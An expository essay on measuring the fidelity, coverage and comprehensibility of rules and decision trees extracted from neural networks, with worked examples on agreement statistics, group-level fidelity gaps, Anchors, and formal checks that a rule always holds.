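# Measuring the fidelity, coverage and comprehensibility of rules and decision trees extracted from neural networks

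## Extracted rules and trees, and the scores they are given

Rule extraction approximates a trained neural network with a model that a person can read, usually a set of if-then rules or a decision tree. The readable model is a surrogate that people consult to find out what the network does. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988 and reports a burst of work in the 1990s, a decline, and a revival in recent years as interest in interpretability returned.

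Someone who wants a readable model may still have reason to train a neural network, because on some problems networks predict better than the readable alternatives (Craven, 1996, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*). A surrogate extracted from the network is meant to keep that advantage in a readable form. To judge whether it does, researchers have measured how often the surrogate agrees with the network, how many inputs its rules cover, how large it is, and how well people can use it. A surrogate can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

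### What the network computes

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers, the input features, through successive layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results to a constant called the bias. If the unit is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), it outputs this sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. In a classifier, the last layer produces a score for each class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

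None of these steps is hard to follow. The trouble, as Craven explains, is that a typical network has hundreds or thousands of weights, that the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others, and that a meaningful concept often exists in the network only as a pattern across many units. (Current networks are far larger.)

His smallest example is worth having in full, because it is small enough to check by hand. Five yes/no features, x1 to x5, feed a single output unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. The output is 1 when the total exceeds zero, and 0 otherwise. Three rules reproduce this network exactly:

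- if x1 and x2 and x3, then 1
- if x1 and x2 and not x5, then 1
- if x1 and x3 and not x5, then 1

Every other input gives 0. In the second rule, x1 and x2 contribute 10 and the absent x5 subtracts nothing, so the result is 10 − 9, which is above zero. The rule holds whatever the remaining features are, because x3 can only raise the total and x4 has no weight.

### The forms a surrogate can take

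The table uses an imaginary lender, with income and debt in thousands.

| Form | How it produces an output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Gives its output when all its conditions hold | If income < 20 and debt > 5, refuse |
| Unordered rule set | Every rule whose conditions hold applies | If debt > 10, refuse. If income > 60, grant |
| Ordered rule list | The first rule whose conditions hold decides | If debt > 10, refuse; else if income > 60, grant; else refuse |
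| Decision tree with single-feature tests | The answers to successive tests lead to a leaf, which holds the output | Debt > 10? Yes: refuse. No: income > 60? Yes: grant. No: refuse |
| Oblique rule or tree | Tests a weighted sum of features | If 2 × debt − income > 5, refuse |

Ordered and unordered rules have to be read differently. An applicant with a debt of 12 and an income of 70 meets both rules of the unordered set, so the set needs a way to break ties, such as a vote. An applicant with a debt of 5 and an income of 30 meets neither rule, so the set also needs a default rule, which gives the output when no other rule applies. The ordered list has no ties, but its second rule means "income above 60 and debt of 10 or less", so a reader has to remember the earlier condition, and in a list of forty rules there are many to remember.

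A tree avoids both problems because every input follows exactly one path from the top to a leaf. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) point out in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* that each path amounts to one if-then rule. However, an ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, which cuts the input space parallel to an axis, while a network's weighted sums generally cut it at a slant. The tree therefore has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase, and a closer approximation takes more steps. Oblique tests avoid this by combining several features to cut at a slant, and *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) presents an exact conversion of networks into trees of this type. But a test that combines thirty features is about as hard to read as the network unit it came from.

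Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, used another compact form, the M-of-N rule, which applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold. In this notation, Craven's three rules become one, which requires x1 and at least two of the conditions x2, x3 and not-x5.

### Queries alone, or weights and units as well

Extraction methods differ in whether they use the network's internal structure. A pedagogical method, such as Craven's TREPAN, feeds inputs to the network, records the outputs and fits rules or a tree to the pairs. A decompositional method describes each hidden and output unit by rules, then combines these into rules that relate the network's inputs to its outputs. Methods that combine the two approaches are called "eclectic". Craven calls pedagogical methods "global" and decompositional methods "local", which can be confusing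 because most writers now use "local" for an explanation of a single prediction.

A pedagogical method works on any model that can be queried, but it uses only the model's outputs as evidence. A decompositional method uses evidence about the individual units, which often requires extra assumptions. Towell and Shavlik had to assume that every unit is close to fully on or fully off, and that training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly unchanged. The first assumption suits the S-shaped units of their day better than ReLUs, whose output has no upper limit.

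### The four criteria of 1995

The usual names for the scores come from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), which proposed judging extracted rules by fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Andrews and colleagues worried that networks would fall short of their potential without some capacity for explanation. Zhou still called these criteria the prevailing framework in *Rule Extraction* (2004).

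Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the surrogate and the network give the same output. Zhou writes it as

fidelity = 1 − Prob{ f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x) }

where f_R is the function the rules compute, f_N the function the network computes, and x ranges over a test set. Accuracy has the same form with the correct label in place of f_N(x). For networks that output a quantity instead of a class, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, subtract the average relative difference between the two predictions from 1.

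A surrogate's fidelity depends on the stated distribution of inputs. Suppose someone deletes the third rule from the surrogate for Craven's network and keeps 0 as the default. The shortened surrogate differs from the network on only two of the 32 possible inputs, those with x1 and x3 present and x2 and x5 absent. If all inputs are equally likely, its fidelity is 30/32, or about 94%. If those two inputs make up half of the cases the network is actually given, the same surrogate's fidelity is 50%. With all three rules deleted, the surrogate always outputs 0 but still scores 75% when all inputs are equally likely, because the network outputs 0 on 24 of the 32. A fidelity figure therefore means little without the score of a constant output for comparison. Some researchers compute fidelity separately for each class for this reason, according to the catalogue of explanation metrics kept by DFKI,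 the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.

Early studies did not always measure fidelity on held-out examples. Towell and Shavlik estimated accuracy on held-out examples, using ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation, but reported fidelity on the networks' training examples. On two DNA classification problems, their M-of-N rules agreed with the networks on 93% and 99% of those examples. Unlike many later papers, they also reported fidelity separately for examples the network got right and those it got wrong. Where the network was wrong, the rules matched it only 31% of the time on the first problem and 10% on the second. Someone reading the rules to find the network's mistakes would have missed most of them, despite the high overall fidelity.

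For a user, comprehensibility is how quickly and correctly people can use a surrogate for a stated task. That is expensive to test, and from the beginning researchers have measured the surrogate's size instead. Towell and Shavlik, who conceded that the concept is ill-defined, counted rules and conditions. A rival method produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions on one of the DNA problems, while their own produced fewer rules than the set biologists had supplied at the start, which they used as the standard for readability. They then read the individual rules and found them "somewhat murky", though much clearer than the 3,000 network connections behind them. Schaaf and colleagues use the average number of tests needed to reach a leaf, and also inspect the trees by eye. Such counts can at least rule out a surrogate that is too large. Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023) observe in *Re-interpreting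 rules interpretability* that supposedly readable types of model are often too large and complex in practice for anyone to understand.

The name of the consistency criterion is ambiguous. In the 1995 scheme, rules are consistent if extraction from different training sessions yields rules that classify the test examples identically. In the neighbouring field of rule learning, rules are consistent if they predict the correct class for every example, as in the textbook by Fürnkranz et al. (2012), *Foundations of Rule Learning*. Stability is a better name for the 1995 property, and it can usefully cover the features that rules test as well as their outputs. Two trees might classify every test example alike while testing different features. They would be perfectly consistent under the 1995 definition, although their readers would form different ideas of what drives the decision. Munoz and colleagues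 therefore refit the surrogate on resampled data and check whether it keeps using the same features.

The four do not include coverage, which is the share of inputs that satisfy the conditions of at least one rule. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list it as "completeness". Coverage can be measured over a data set or over the volume of the input space, and the two results may differ widely. Craven's three rules cover 8 of the 32 possible inputs, or 25% by volume, but they would cover 50% of a data set in which x1 is always present and the other features vary evenly. Low coverage is not a defect here, because the default rule is right about all the other inputs. A companion score, rule precision, is the share of a rule's covered inputs for which the network gives the same output as the rule. If the second rule is shortened to "if x1 and x2, then 1", it covers eight inputs instead of four, but the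 network outputs 1 for only six of them, so the rule's precision drops from 100% to 75%.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

The scores that should count depend on the surrogate's purpose. Zhou argued that the field had confused two aims. One is to obtain an accurate and readable model, with the network only as a tool, which he calls rule extraction *using* neural networks. The other is to understand how a particular trained network works, which he calls rule extraction *for* neural networks. These aims conflict when the network errs, because a surrogate cannot match both the network and the correct label. Zhou would therefore drop fidelity as a criterion for the first aim and accuracy as a criterion for the second.

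I think Zhou's distinction is right, and it changes how one reads old results. On one of the DNA problems, Towell and Shavlik's rules were slightly more accurate on test examples than the networks they came from, though the difference was within statistical noise. That is welcome for a laboratory that intends to discard the network and use the rules. But if an auditor has to say what the network will do, each case the rules get right and the network gets wrong is an error in the explanation. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an organisation may well keep the network running and show people the rules. It then needs fidelity whether or not it also cares about accuracy.

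### Fidelity and faithfulness

Even perfect fidelity means only that the extracted rules or tree give the same outputs as the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation and believes that the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

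Fidelity is a test of faithfulness only if two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the model assumption, and they identify it as one that other researchers rely on, without judging its merits. It seems safe to assume that models that reason in the same way make the same predictions. If a surrogate refuses a loan that the network grants, it cannot correctly describe how the network reached that decision. It is much less safe to assume that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. Suppose that in a lender's records, the applicants with a debt above 10 are exactly those who have missed a payment. A network that uses only the debt and a tree that tests only for missed payments will agree on every record, but the tree will still misrepresent what the network uses.

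People also cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, anyone able to do so would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They are equally wary of judging faithfulness by how well users perform with the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and in which regions of the input space, rather than whether it is faithful outright, since any simplification loses something.

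### What each kind of evidence can answer

Mathematical analysis can establish whether a surrogate and a network agree on every input in some region, and how far agreement on a sample supports a claim about unsampled inputs. Benchmarks measure how much a surrogate of a given size agrees with the network on familiar data, and tests on shifted data measure how much of that agreement remains.

All of this concerns outputs, so it leaves largely open whether the surrogate is faithful to the network's mechanism. To test that, researchers can plant a known rule in a network and see whether extraction recovers it, or alter units inside the network and see whether its output changes as expected from the surrogate. Testing comprehensibility requires human readers. Researchers can give them the surrogate and a new input, ask them to predict its output, and record their errors and time. Readers' beliefs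 about the network need a separate check, because readers may predict the surrogate's output without a mistake and still hold a false belief about the network.

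## What agreement with the network proves mathematically

Fidelity is an average over inputs, and much of what can be proved from it follows from that. For a network f, a surrogate g and an input x drawn from the evaluation distribution μ, the disagreement rate d is the probability that g(x) ≠ f(x), and fidelity is 1 − d. The disagreement rate is also the expected value of a penalty that is 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they match. Replacing this penalty with others gives the versions of fidelity used for probabilities and for quantities.

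### One boundary, several scores

Suppose a network takes two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and outputs yes when x1 + x2 exceeds 1. Its boundary is a diagonal of the unit square. The surrogate is the rule "if x1 > 0.5, then yes; otherwise no". The two models disagree in two triangles, one where x1 is above 0.5 but x2 is too small to bring the sum above 1, and one where x1 is below 0.5 but x2 is large enough to do so. Each is a right triangle with two sides of length 0.5, so its area is 1/8. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, the models disagree on a fraction d = 1/4 of them, and fidelity is 75%.

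Suppose that x1 always equals x2 in the available data. Then the sum exceeds 1 exactly when x1 exceeds 0.5, so the same rule has a fidelity of 100%, although it ignores a feature that the network uses. Fidelity can fall if inputs leave that line, and it would be zero if they all came from the two triangles where the rule and the network disagree.

A tree can do better than 75% on evenly spread inputs. Cut the square into k vertical strips of equal width, and in each strip compare x2 with the height of the diagonal at the strip's midpoint. That takes two leaves per strip, or 2k in all. Inside a strip, the tree's flat boundary crosses the slanted one halfway along and leaves two small triangles of disagreement, with a combined area of 1/(4k²). Adding up the k strips gives

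fidelity = 1 − 1/(4k)

With one strip, the tree's fidelity is again 75%. Reaching 98% takes 13 strips, or 26 leaves, and reaching 99.9% takes 500 leaves, but the single oblique condition "x1 + x2 > 1" matches the network exactly.

The 26-leaf tree disagrees with the network only near the diagonal. In the band where x1 + x2 is within 1/26 of 1, which covers about 7.5% of the square, the tree agrees with the network on only about 75% of inputs. A rejected applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision may well be in that band.

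Because a network will label any input, researchers can generate as many test inputs as they like, but the distribution of these inputs differs from that of the real data. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise to records from a US census data set and found that about 73% of the resulting records contained impossible values, mostly negative capital gains or losses. Fidelity measured on these records would mostly be agreement with the network on impossible inputs. Preserving the correlations between features did not help, but resampling from nearby real records produced no impossible values.

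### Probabilities and quantities

Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become a yes, so two models can agree on every label and still differ widely in confidence. For surrogates that output probabilities, Burger replaces the 0-or-1 penalty with a squared difference:

D(g, f) = E[ (g(x) − f(x))² ]

In forecasting, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. If the network's probabilities were the true probabilities of the events, D would be how much worse the surrogate's average Brier score was than the network's.

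A raw value of D is hard to judge alone, so Burger also compares it with the disagreement of a reference predictor r, such as a constant:

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

A surrogate scores 1 if it agrees exactly with the network, 0 if it does only as well as the reference, and below 0 if it does worse. In one experiment, Burger trained a small network on artificial data, chose 50 inputs near its decision boundary, and fitted a simple logistic model around each as a local surrogate. Average skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.26 close to the input being explained. Only 4.3% of the test points lay that close, so they hardly affected the average. The same arithmetic applies to a tree that covers the whole input space.

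In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) give an example of a rule that usually matches a network's labels but not its probabilities. They studied networks that fill in missing labels in a table from the labelled rows, without further training. For one of these, TabICLv2, they found a simple substitute for the last step, which assigns each row to the class whose average internal representation is nearest. Because this rule works on the network's internal representations, it is much less readable than a tree over the original features. Over 49 data sets, it gave the network's label 92.2% of the time on average. However, its calibration error, the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.463, against 0.042 for the network, so the rule's probabilities were a very poor guide to the network's confidence.

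When the output is a quantity, a common choice is R², the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − E[ (f(x) − g(x))² ] / Var f(x)

R² is the skill score with the network's average output as the reference. The relative difference that Munoz and colleagues use has no such reference, and it depends on where zero falls on the scale. Predictions of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius differ by 50%, but by only about 3% when converted to kelvin. R² is the same in both units. However, even an R² of 0.92 leaves a typical disagreement of √0.08, or 28%, of the standard deviation of the network's outputs.

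### What a finite test can establish

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on 392 of 400 test inputs, or 98%. The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1−p)/n), runs from 96.6% to 99.4%. It is a poor choice here. In simulations for *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found it among the least accurate methods for small samples and scores near 100%. The Wilson interval does better:

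[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) derives the interval by finding all the true agreement rates that would make the observed count unsurprising, which means solving a quadratic equation. The centre of the interval is roughly the agreement rate after adding four imaginary tests, two of them agreements. For 392 agreements in 400 tests, the interval runs from about 96.1% to 99.0%.

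If the surrogate agrees with the network on all n inputs, the textbook interval shrinks to the single point 100%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes this as "implying certainty simply because no events were observed". A better bound is the largest disagreement rate d that would still produce n agreements in a row with at least 5% probability. That probability is (1 − d)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when d is about 3/n. So 400 tests without a disagreement give an upper bound of 0.75% on d, and lowering the bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000. No finite number of random tests on a continuous input space brings the bound to zero.

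All of this assumes independent tests. Anglin warns that texts by the same person are not independent, and the same is true of repeated records of one patient or borrower. If the 400 inputs are four visits each from 100 patients, and the surrogate always agrees or disagrees on all four together, there are only 100 independent tests. The interval then widens to about 93–99.4%.

### Rare outputs and Cohen's kappa

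If a network outputs yes on 5% of inputs, a surrogate that always outputs no has a fidelity of 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two unrelated models with the same output frequencies would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, which is ordinary fidelity, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the network outputs yes at rate q and the surrogate at rate s, then p_e = qs + (1 − q)(1 − s). When q is 5%, a surrogate that always outputs no has s = 0, so p_o and p_e are both 95% and kappa is 0.

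The table shows how informative a fidelity of 98% is, depending on how often the network outputs yes and assuming that the surrogate outputs yes equally often.

| Network outputs yes on | Fidelity of a constant no | Kappa at 98% fidelity | Share of the network's yes outputs that the surrogate matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.96 | 98% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.94 | 95% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.79 | 80% |
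| 2% | 98% | 0.49 | 50% |

Biloš and colleagues require a surrogate to reach a kappa of at least 0.8 and pass other tests before they accept it. A surrogate with 98% fidelity would narrowly miss that threshold if the network output "yes" in only 5% of cases.

Suppose one model copies another's output with some probability and otherwise picks an output at random, with the same frequencies as the other model. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that kappa then equals the probability of copying. In the 5% row, the surrogate agrees with the network as often as a model that copies 79% of the network's outputs and guesses the rest in this way. This interpretation doesn't hold when the two models' output frequencies differ, because kappa then also depends on that difference.

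Kappa is also noisier than fidelity. With 400 tests, the 95% interval around that 0.79 is about 0.65 to 0.93, because the score depends heavily on the roughly 20 inputs for which the network outputs yes. A simpler remedy is to report agreement separately for each output. In the 5% row, that gives 80% for yes and about 99% for no, which most readers will understand more quickly than a kappa of 0.79.

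### Averages that hide a group

Overall fidelity is the average of the fidelity in each group of inputs, weighted by the group's share of μ. Suppose a group makes up 4% of the data, and a surrogate agrees with the network on half of the inputs in that group and on all inputs outside it. Its overall fidelity is 0.96 × 100% + 0.04 × 50% = 98%. In general, if a group has share w and the overall disagreement rate is d, the disagreement rate inside the group can be as high as d/w. At 98% overall fidelity, a group that makes up 2% of the data could have a fidelity of zero.

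A larger overall test does little to reveal disagreement within a small group unless someone breaks the results down by group and each group has enough inputs. Of 400 random inputs, only about 16 would come from a group that makes up 4% of the population. Even if the surrogate matched the network on all 16, a disagreement rate of up to 17% inside the group would remain plausible.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured such gaps on four data sets in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. For small decision trees fitted to neural networks, fidelity for the worst-off group was about one percentage point below average on three of the data sets and 11.5 points below on the fourth, which records whether law students of five racial groups passed the bar exam. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest, and giving small groups more weight when fitting the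 tree did not reliably close the gap.

They also proved a result that matters for anyone using a surrogate to look for discrimination. The parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of yes decisions. The surrogate's parity gap minus the network's equals the difference between the groups' average signed errors, where a case counts as +1 if the surrogate turns a no into a yes, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if the two agree. Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the network on half of the 4% group, always by turning a refusal into an approval. It then overstates that group's approval rate by 50 percentage points, even though its overall fidelity is 98%. If the disagreements go both ways in equal numbers, the approval rate is correct, but the surrogate is still wrong about half of the group's members.

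### From fidelity to accuracy

Let h(x) be the correct label. If one model is right about an input and the other is wrong, they disagree on it. Therefore

accuracy of g − accuracy of f = Prob{ g right, f wrong } − Prob{ g wrong, f right }

Both probabilities on the right are parts of d, so

−d ≤ accuracy of g − accuracy of f ≤ d

If a network is 97% accurate and its surrogate has 98% fidelity on the same distribution, the surrogate's accuracy is between 95% and 99%. At 100% fidelity the two accuracies are equal, as with the exact rule lists in *NN2Rules* (2022).

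The bound applies to totals, so a surrogate can satisfy it and still miss most of the network's errors. Take 1,000 inputs with two possible labels, where the network is wrong on 30 and the surrogate disagrees with it on 20. If all 20 disagreements fall among the network's 30 errors, the surrogate labels those 20 correctly and reproduces only 10 of the errors. It has 98% fidelity and 99% accuracy, but someone who studies it to find out where the network fails will miss two thirds of the failures. Towell and Shavlik's rules, which missed most of their networks' errors, came close to this. Guaranteeing that a surrogate reproduces nine tenths of these errors would require d to be at most 0.3%, and it takes about 1,000 tests with no disagreements to support that. If labels are available, it is easier to collect the network's known errors and measure fidelity on those alone.

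The opposite problem is that two accurate models will usually agree even if they share nothing but the task. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree at least 81% of the time. With two labels and 97% accuracy each, they agree about 94% of the time. A tree trained on correct labels, without using the network, could therefore have a fidelity of 94%, or more if the tree and the network fail on the same hard cases.

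Biloš and colleagues report that two of their networks, which turn their internal representations into predictions in quite different ways, gave the same label 93.4% of the time. The surrogate for one of these networks, TabPFNv2, agreed with TabPFNv2 on 87.4% of cases and with the other network on 86.2%. Its fidelity would therefore have been nearly as high if it had been measured against the wrong network.

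Cohen's kappa does not remove this kind of agreement, because it corrects only for output frequencies. A related score called error consistency does remove it. It uses the same formula, but p_o is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected from their accuracies alone. In the example with 1,000 inputs, fidelity is 98% whether the disagreements are all network errors that the surrogate corrects or all new errors that it adds to the network's own. Error consistency is 0.49 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. However, it requires correct labels, and Klein and colleagues found in simulations that its 95% interval can still be 0.2 wide after 400 trials.

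### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou went further, arguing that extracted rules sometimes have to give up either fidelity to the network or accuracy. He imagined adding to the test set one example that the network gets wrong, while the rules can still be changed to fit it. The rules' accuracy falls if they give the network's output, and their fidelity falls if they give the correct label. He had met this problem in his own work, where one configuration of an algorithm produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy and another did the reverse. The 1995 criteria include both fidelity and accuracy but don't specify which should take priority.

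He resolves this by separating extraction *using* networks from extraction *for* networks and keeping only one of the two scores for each. He ranks the first as the main goal, because the reason to train a network is that it is more accurate than other methods on some problems. If another method were more accurate, people should use that instead, so agreement with the network has no value in itself. His secondary goal is to understand the network. For that goal, he considers it undesirable for rules to be more accurate than the network, because such rules cannot show how it works. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, defends the same split and sees no coherent halfway point between the two goals.

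The dilemma is real but narrower than it sounds. On inputs that the network gets right, matching the network and being correct are the same thing. On its errors, a surrogate can achieve at most one of the two. If the network's error rate is e, it follows that

fidelity + accuracy ≤ 2 − e

For a network with 3% error, a tree's fidelity and accuracy can add up to at most 197%. A tree with 90% fidelity and 90% accuracy totals 180%, so a better tree could improve on both scores. One score has to be traded for the other only when the total is close to the limit.

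Fidelity, the score that Zhou would drop, is also worth measuring because correct labels can be expensive. Accuracy requires them, whereas fidelity uses the network's outputs as labels. Suppose a hospital has established on a labelled sample that its network is 97% accurate, and then finds that a tree disagrees with the network on 1% of a large unlabelled sample from the same population. The tree is at least 96% accurate, give or take sampling error, which is useful to know even if the hospital intends to discard the network.

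When the aim is to understand the network, a surrogate's accuracy is a poor target, but it can help show that the two disagree. A surrogate that is more accurate than its network must be correcting some of the network's errors, so readers won't see those errors in the surrogate. Equal accuracy is less informative, because a surrogate can correct some errors and introduce just as many new ones.

Accuracy also matters if people use the surrogate to learn about the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it, with an R² of 0.92 between the two. Against the actual costs, the network's R² was 0.87 and the surrogate's was 0.67, while a linear model trained directly on the data reached 0.78. Someone who wanted a simple account of what drives insurance costs would therefore have done better with the direct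 model. If the network had predicted the true average cost for every kind of customer, a least-squares linear fit to its output would have been as good as any linear model can be. The surrogate's shortfall must therefore come from network errors that it copied, or from chance in the samples.

Fidelity and performance can diverge even further when a model acts repeatedly and its actions determine what it encounters next. Bewley describes an experiment with decision trees fitted to car-driving programs. The largest trees matched the original program on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes. The test cases came from situations the original program had encountered while driving. A tree that drives the car itself soon reaches other situations, and its fidelity there has to be measured separately, with the tree in control.

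## Coverage of the input space, and proofs that a rule always holds

Fidelity counts all agreements with the network equally, whether they come from the default rule or another rule. Coverage measures how often the rules other than the default apply, which a reader of the rules also needs to know. A rule that applies can still disagree with the network. Sampling can show that such disagreements are rare, but only a proof can show that they never happen.

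### Coverage by data and by volume

Suppose ten features each run from 0 to 1, and a rule requires all ten to be below 0.5. The rule covers a box with a volume of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1% of the input space. But if 95% of records are below 0.5 on each feature, independently of the other features, the rule covers 0.95¹⁰, or about 60% of the data. If the same 95% of records are below 0.5 on every feature, it covers 95% of the data.

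Volume also depends on choices unrelated to the network. If incomes range from 1 to 10,000 (in thousands), the condition "income < 100" covers about 1% of the range, but half of it on a logarithmic scale. A single new record with an income of 100,000 would cut the 1% to 0.1% but barely change coverage by data. Coverage by data is the better measure of how often a rule will be useful, but volume matters more when inputs could come from anywhere in the box.

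Rules can overlap, so their combined coverage can be less than the sum of their separate coverages. Each of the three rules for Craven's five-feature network covers 12.5% of the possible inputs, but together they cover 25%, not 37.5%, because two inputs satisfy all three. This overlap is harmless, since the rules give the same output. If overlapping rules give different outputs, at least one rule is wrong about the network on each input they share, so precise rules cannot conflict often. Two rules that each cover 20% of inputs with 95% precision are each wrong on 1% of all inputs, so they can conflict on at most 2%, provided that both precision figures come from the same distribution.

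### What the default rule contributes

Let c be the coverage of a rule set, p the share of covered inputs on which it gives the network's output, and q the share of uncovered inputs on which the default rule does so. Then

fidelity = cp + (1 − c)q

With c = 0.6, p = 0.99 and q = 0.90, fidelity is 0.594 + 0.36, or 95.4%. The default rule disagrees with the network on 4% of all inputs and the other rules on 0.6%, so the default rule causes 87% of the disagreements. Perfecting the other rules would raise fidelity only to 96%.

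A fidelity figure for a rule set is hard to interpret without the rule set's coverage, because researchers could report three different figures for these rules. Agreement is 99% on covered inputs alone, 95.4% with the default rule, and 59.4% if there is no default rule and a missing output counts as a disagreement.

Fidelity can also be high when the rules contribute almost nothing to it. If they covered only 5% of inputs, with p and q unchanged, fidelity would still be about 90%. A reader would learn only that the surrogate always gives the same answer for the other 95%.

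### Anchors and the price of precision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, made the trade-off between precision and coverage explicit. Their program explains one prediction at a time. It searches for a rule, called an anchor, that the input satisfies and that has a precision of at least 95%, meaning that the model nearly always gives the same output when the rule's conditions hold. If several rules qualify, the program picks the one with the greatest coverage.

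The search starts from an empty rule, which every input satisfies, and adds one condition at a time. Craven's network is small enough that we can follow the search exactly. The network outputs 1 for an input with x1, x2 and x3 present and x5 absent, and a search might go as follows.

| Conditions | Coverage of the 32 inputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% |
| x1 | 50% | 50% |
| x1 and x2 | 25% | 75% |
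| x1 and x2 and x3 | 12.5% | 100% |

At a threshold of 95%, the anchor needs three conditions, while at 70% two would be enough and coverage would double. Adding a condition cannot increase coverage, so the program can discard any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far.

For a larger model, the program has to estimate precision by sampling. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step, generates inputs that satisfy their conditions, and queries the model until it can separate good candidates from bad ones with enough confidence. Coverage takes less computation to estimate because the program only counts how many sampled inputs satisfy the conditions, without querying the model. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) found that the default implementation for text looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the greatest coverage. Shorter anchors tend to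 cover more inputs, but an anchor with one rare word can cover fewer than an anchor with two common words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three data sets, using networks with two layers of 50 units among other models.

| The network predicts | Average precision | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Whether income exceeds $50,000 | 95.6% | 7.6% |
| Whether a released prisoner is re-arrested | 93.4% | 1.1% |
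| Whether a loan goes bad | 96.7% | 16.6% |

A typical anchor for the re-arrest network therefore covers about one case in ninety. Several well-chosen anchors together cover more cases. For another model of the re-arrest data, made of 400 decision trees, an average anchor covered 4.8% of cases, but ten anchors picked to cover as many cases as possible together covered about 50%.

Coverage is lowest where the model is least certain. In one example, the model gave a man a 57% probability of a high income, and the anchor for this prediction had nine conditions, including his country, race, age band and type of job. Almost any change to his record would have changed the prediction. The anchor correctly shows that the case was close, but it applies to hardly anyone else.

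*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines a global score for anchors by averaging the precision of each input's rule over all inputs. This score ignores coverage, so a method that gave every input a rule matching only that input would score 100%.

The sampling can also produce impossible records. For tabular data, the program fixes the features named in the rule and copies the rest from a randomly chosen record, so it may combine "relationship = husband" with the other features of a woman's record. An anchor's precision then partly measures agreement on impossible inputs, as in Burger's experiment with census records. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that anchors with different outputs will seldom apply to the same case, because their precision is high. That is plausible, but the 2% limit calculated above doesn't strictly apply, because each anchor's precision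 is measured on its own mixture of records.

### From high precision to proof

Ribeiro and colleagues describe an anchor as a rule that fixes the prediction so firmly that changes to the other features do not matter. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) treats this as a claim about every possible input and checks it with a logic-based tool. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) applied this kind of test to explanations of neural networks, and at most 25% of those from Anchors and a similar sampling method passed. Failing the test is consistent with 95% precision, which allows exceptions, but it means that the rule cannot be read as one that always holds. For networks that classify text, *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) gives a way to repair an anchor by adding the fewest words needed to make it hold for every allowed change to the rest of the text.

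*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies how hard such checks are. It defines a rule as holding for a network if every input that meets the rule's conditions leads to an output that meets its conclusion, so a single exception refutes the rule. A rule that holds has 100% precision on any distribution where its conditions are sometimes met.

Wurm proves that this check is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, whether the rules test single features, weighted sums or M-of-N conditions. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence lists which hidden units are on and on which side of each threshold the input and output lie. Once these are fixed, the network is a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check whether any input fits the list. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP,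 so a method that was fast on every network would lead to fast methods for every problem in co-NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

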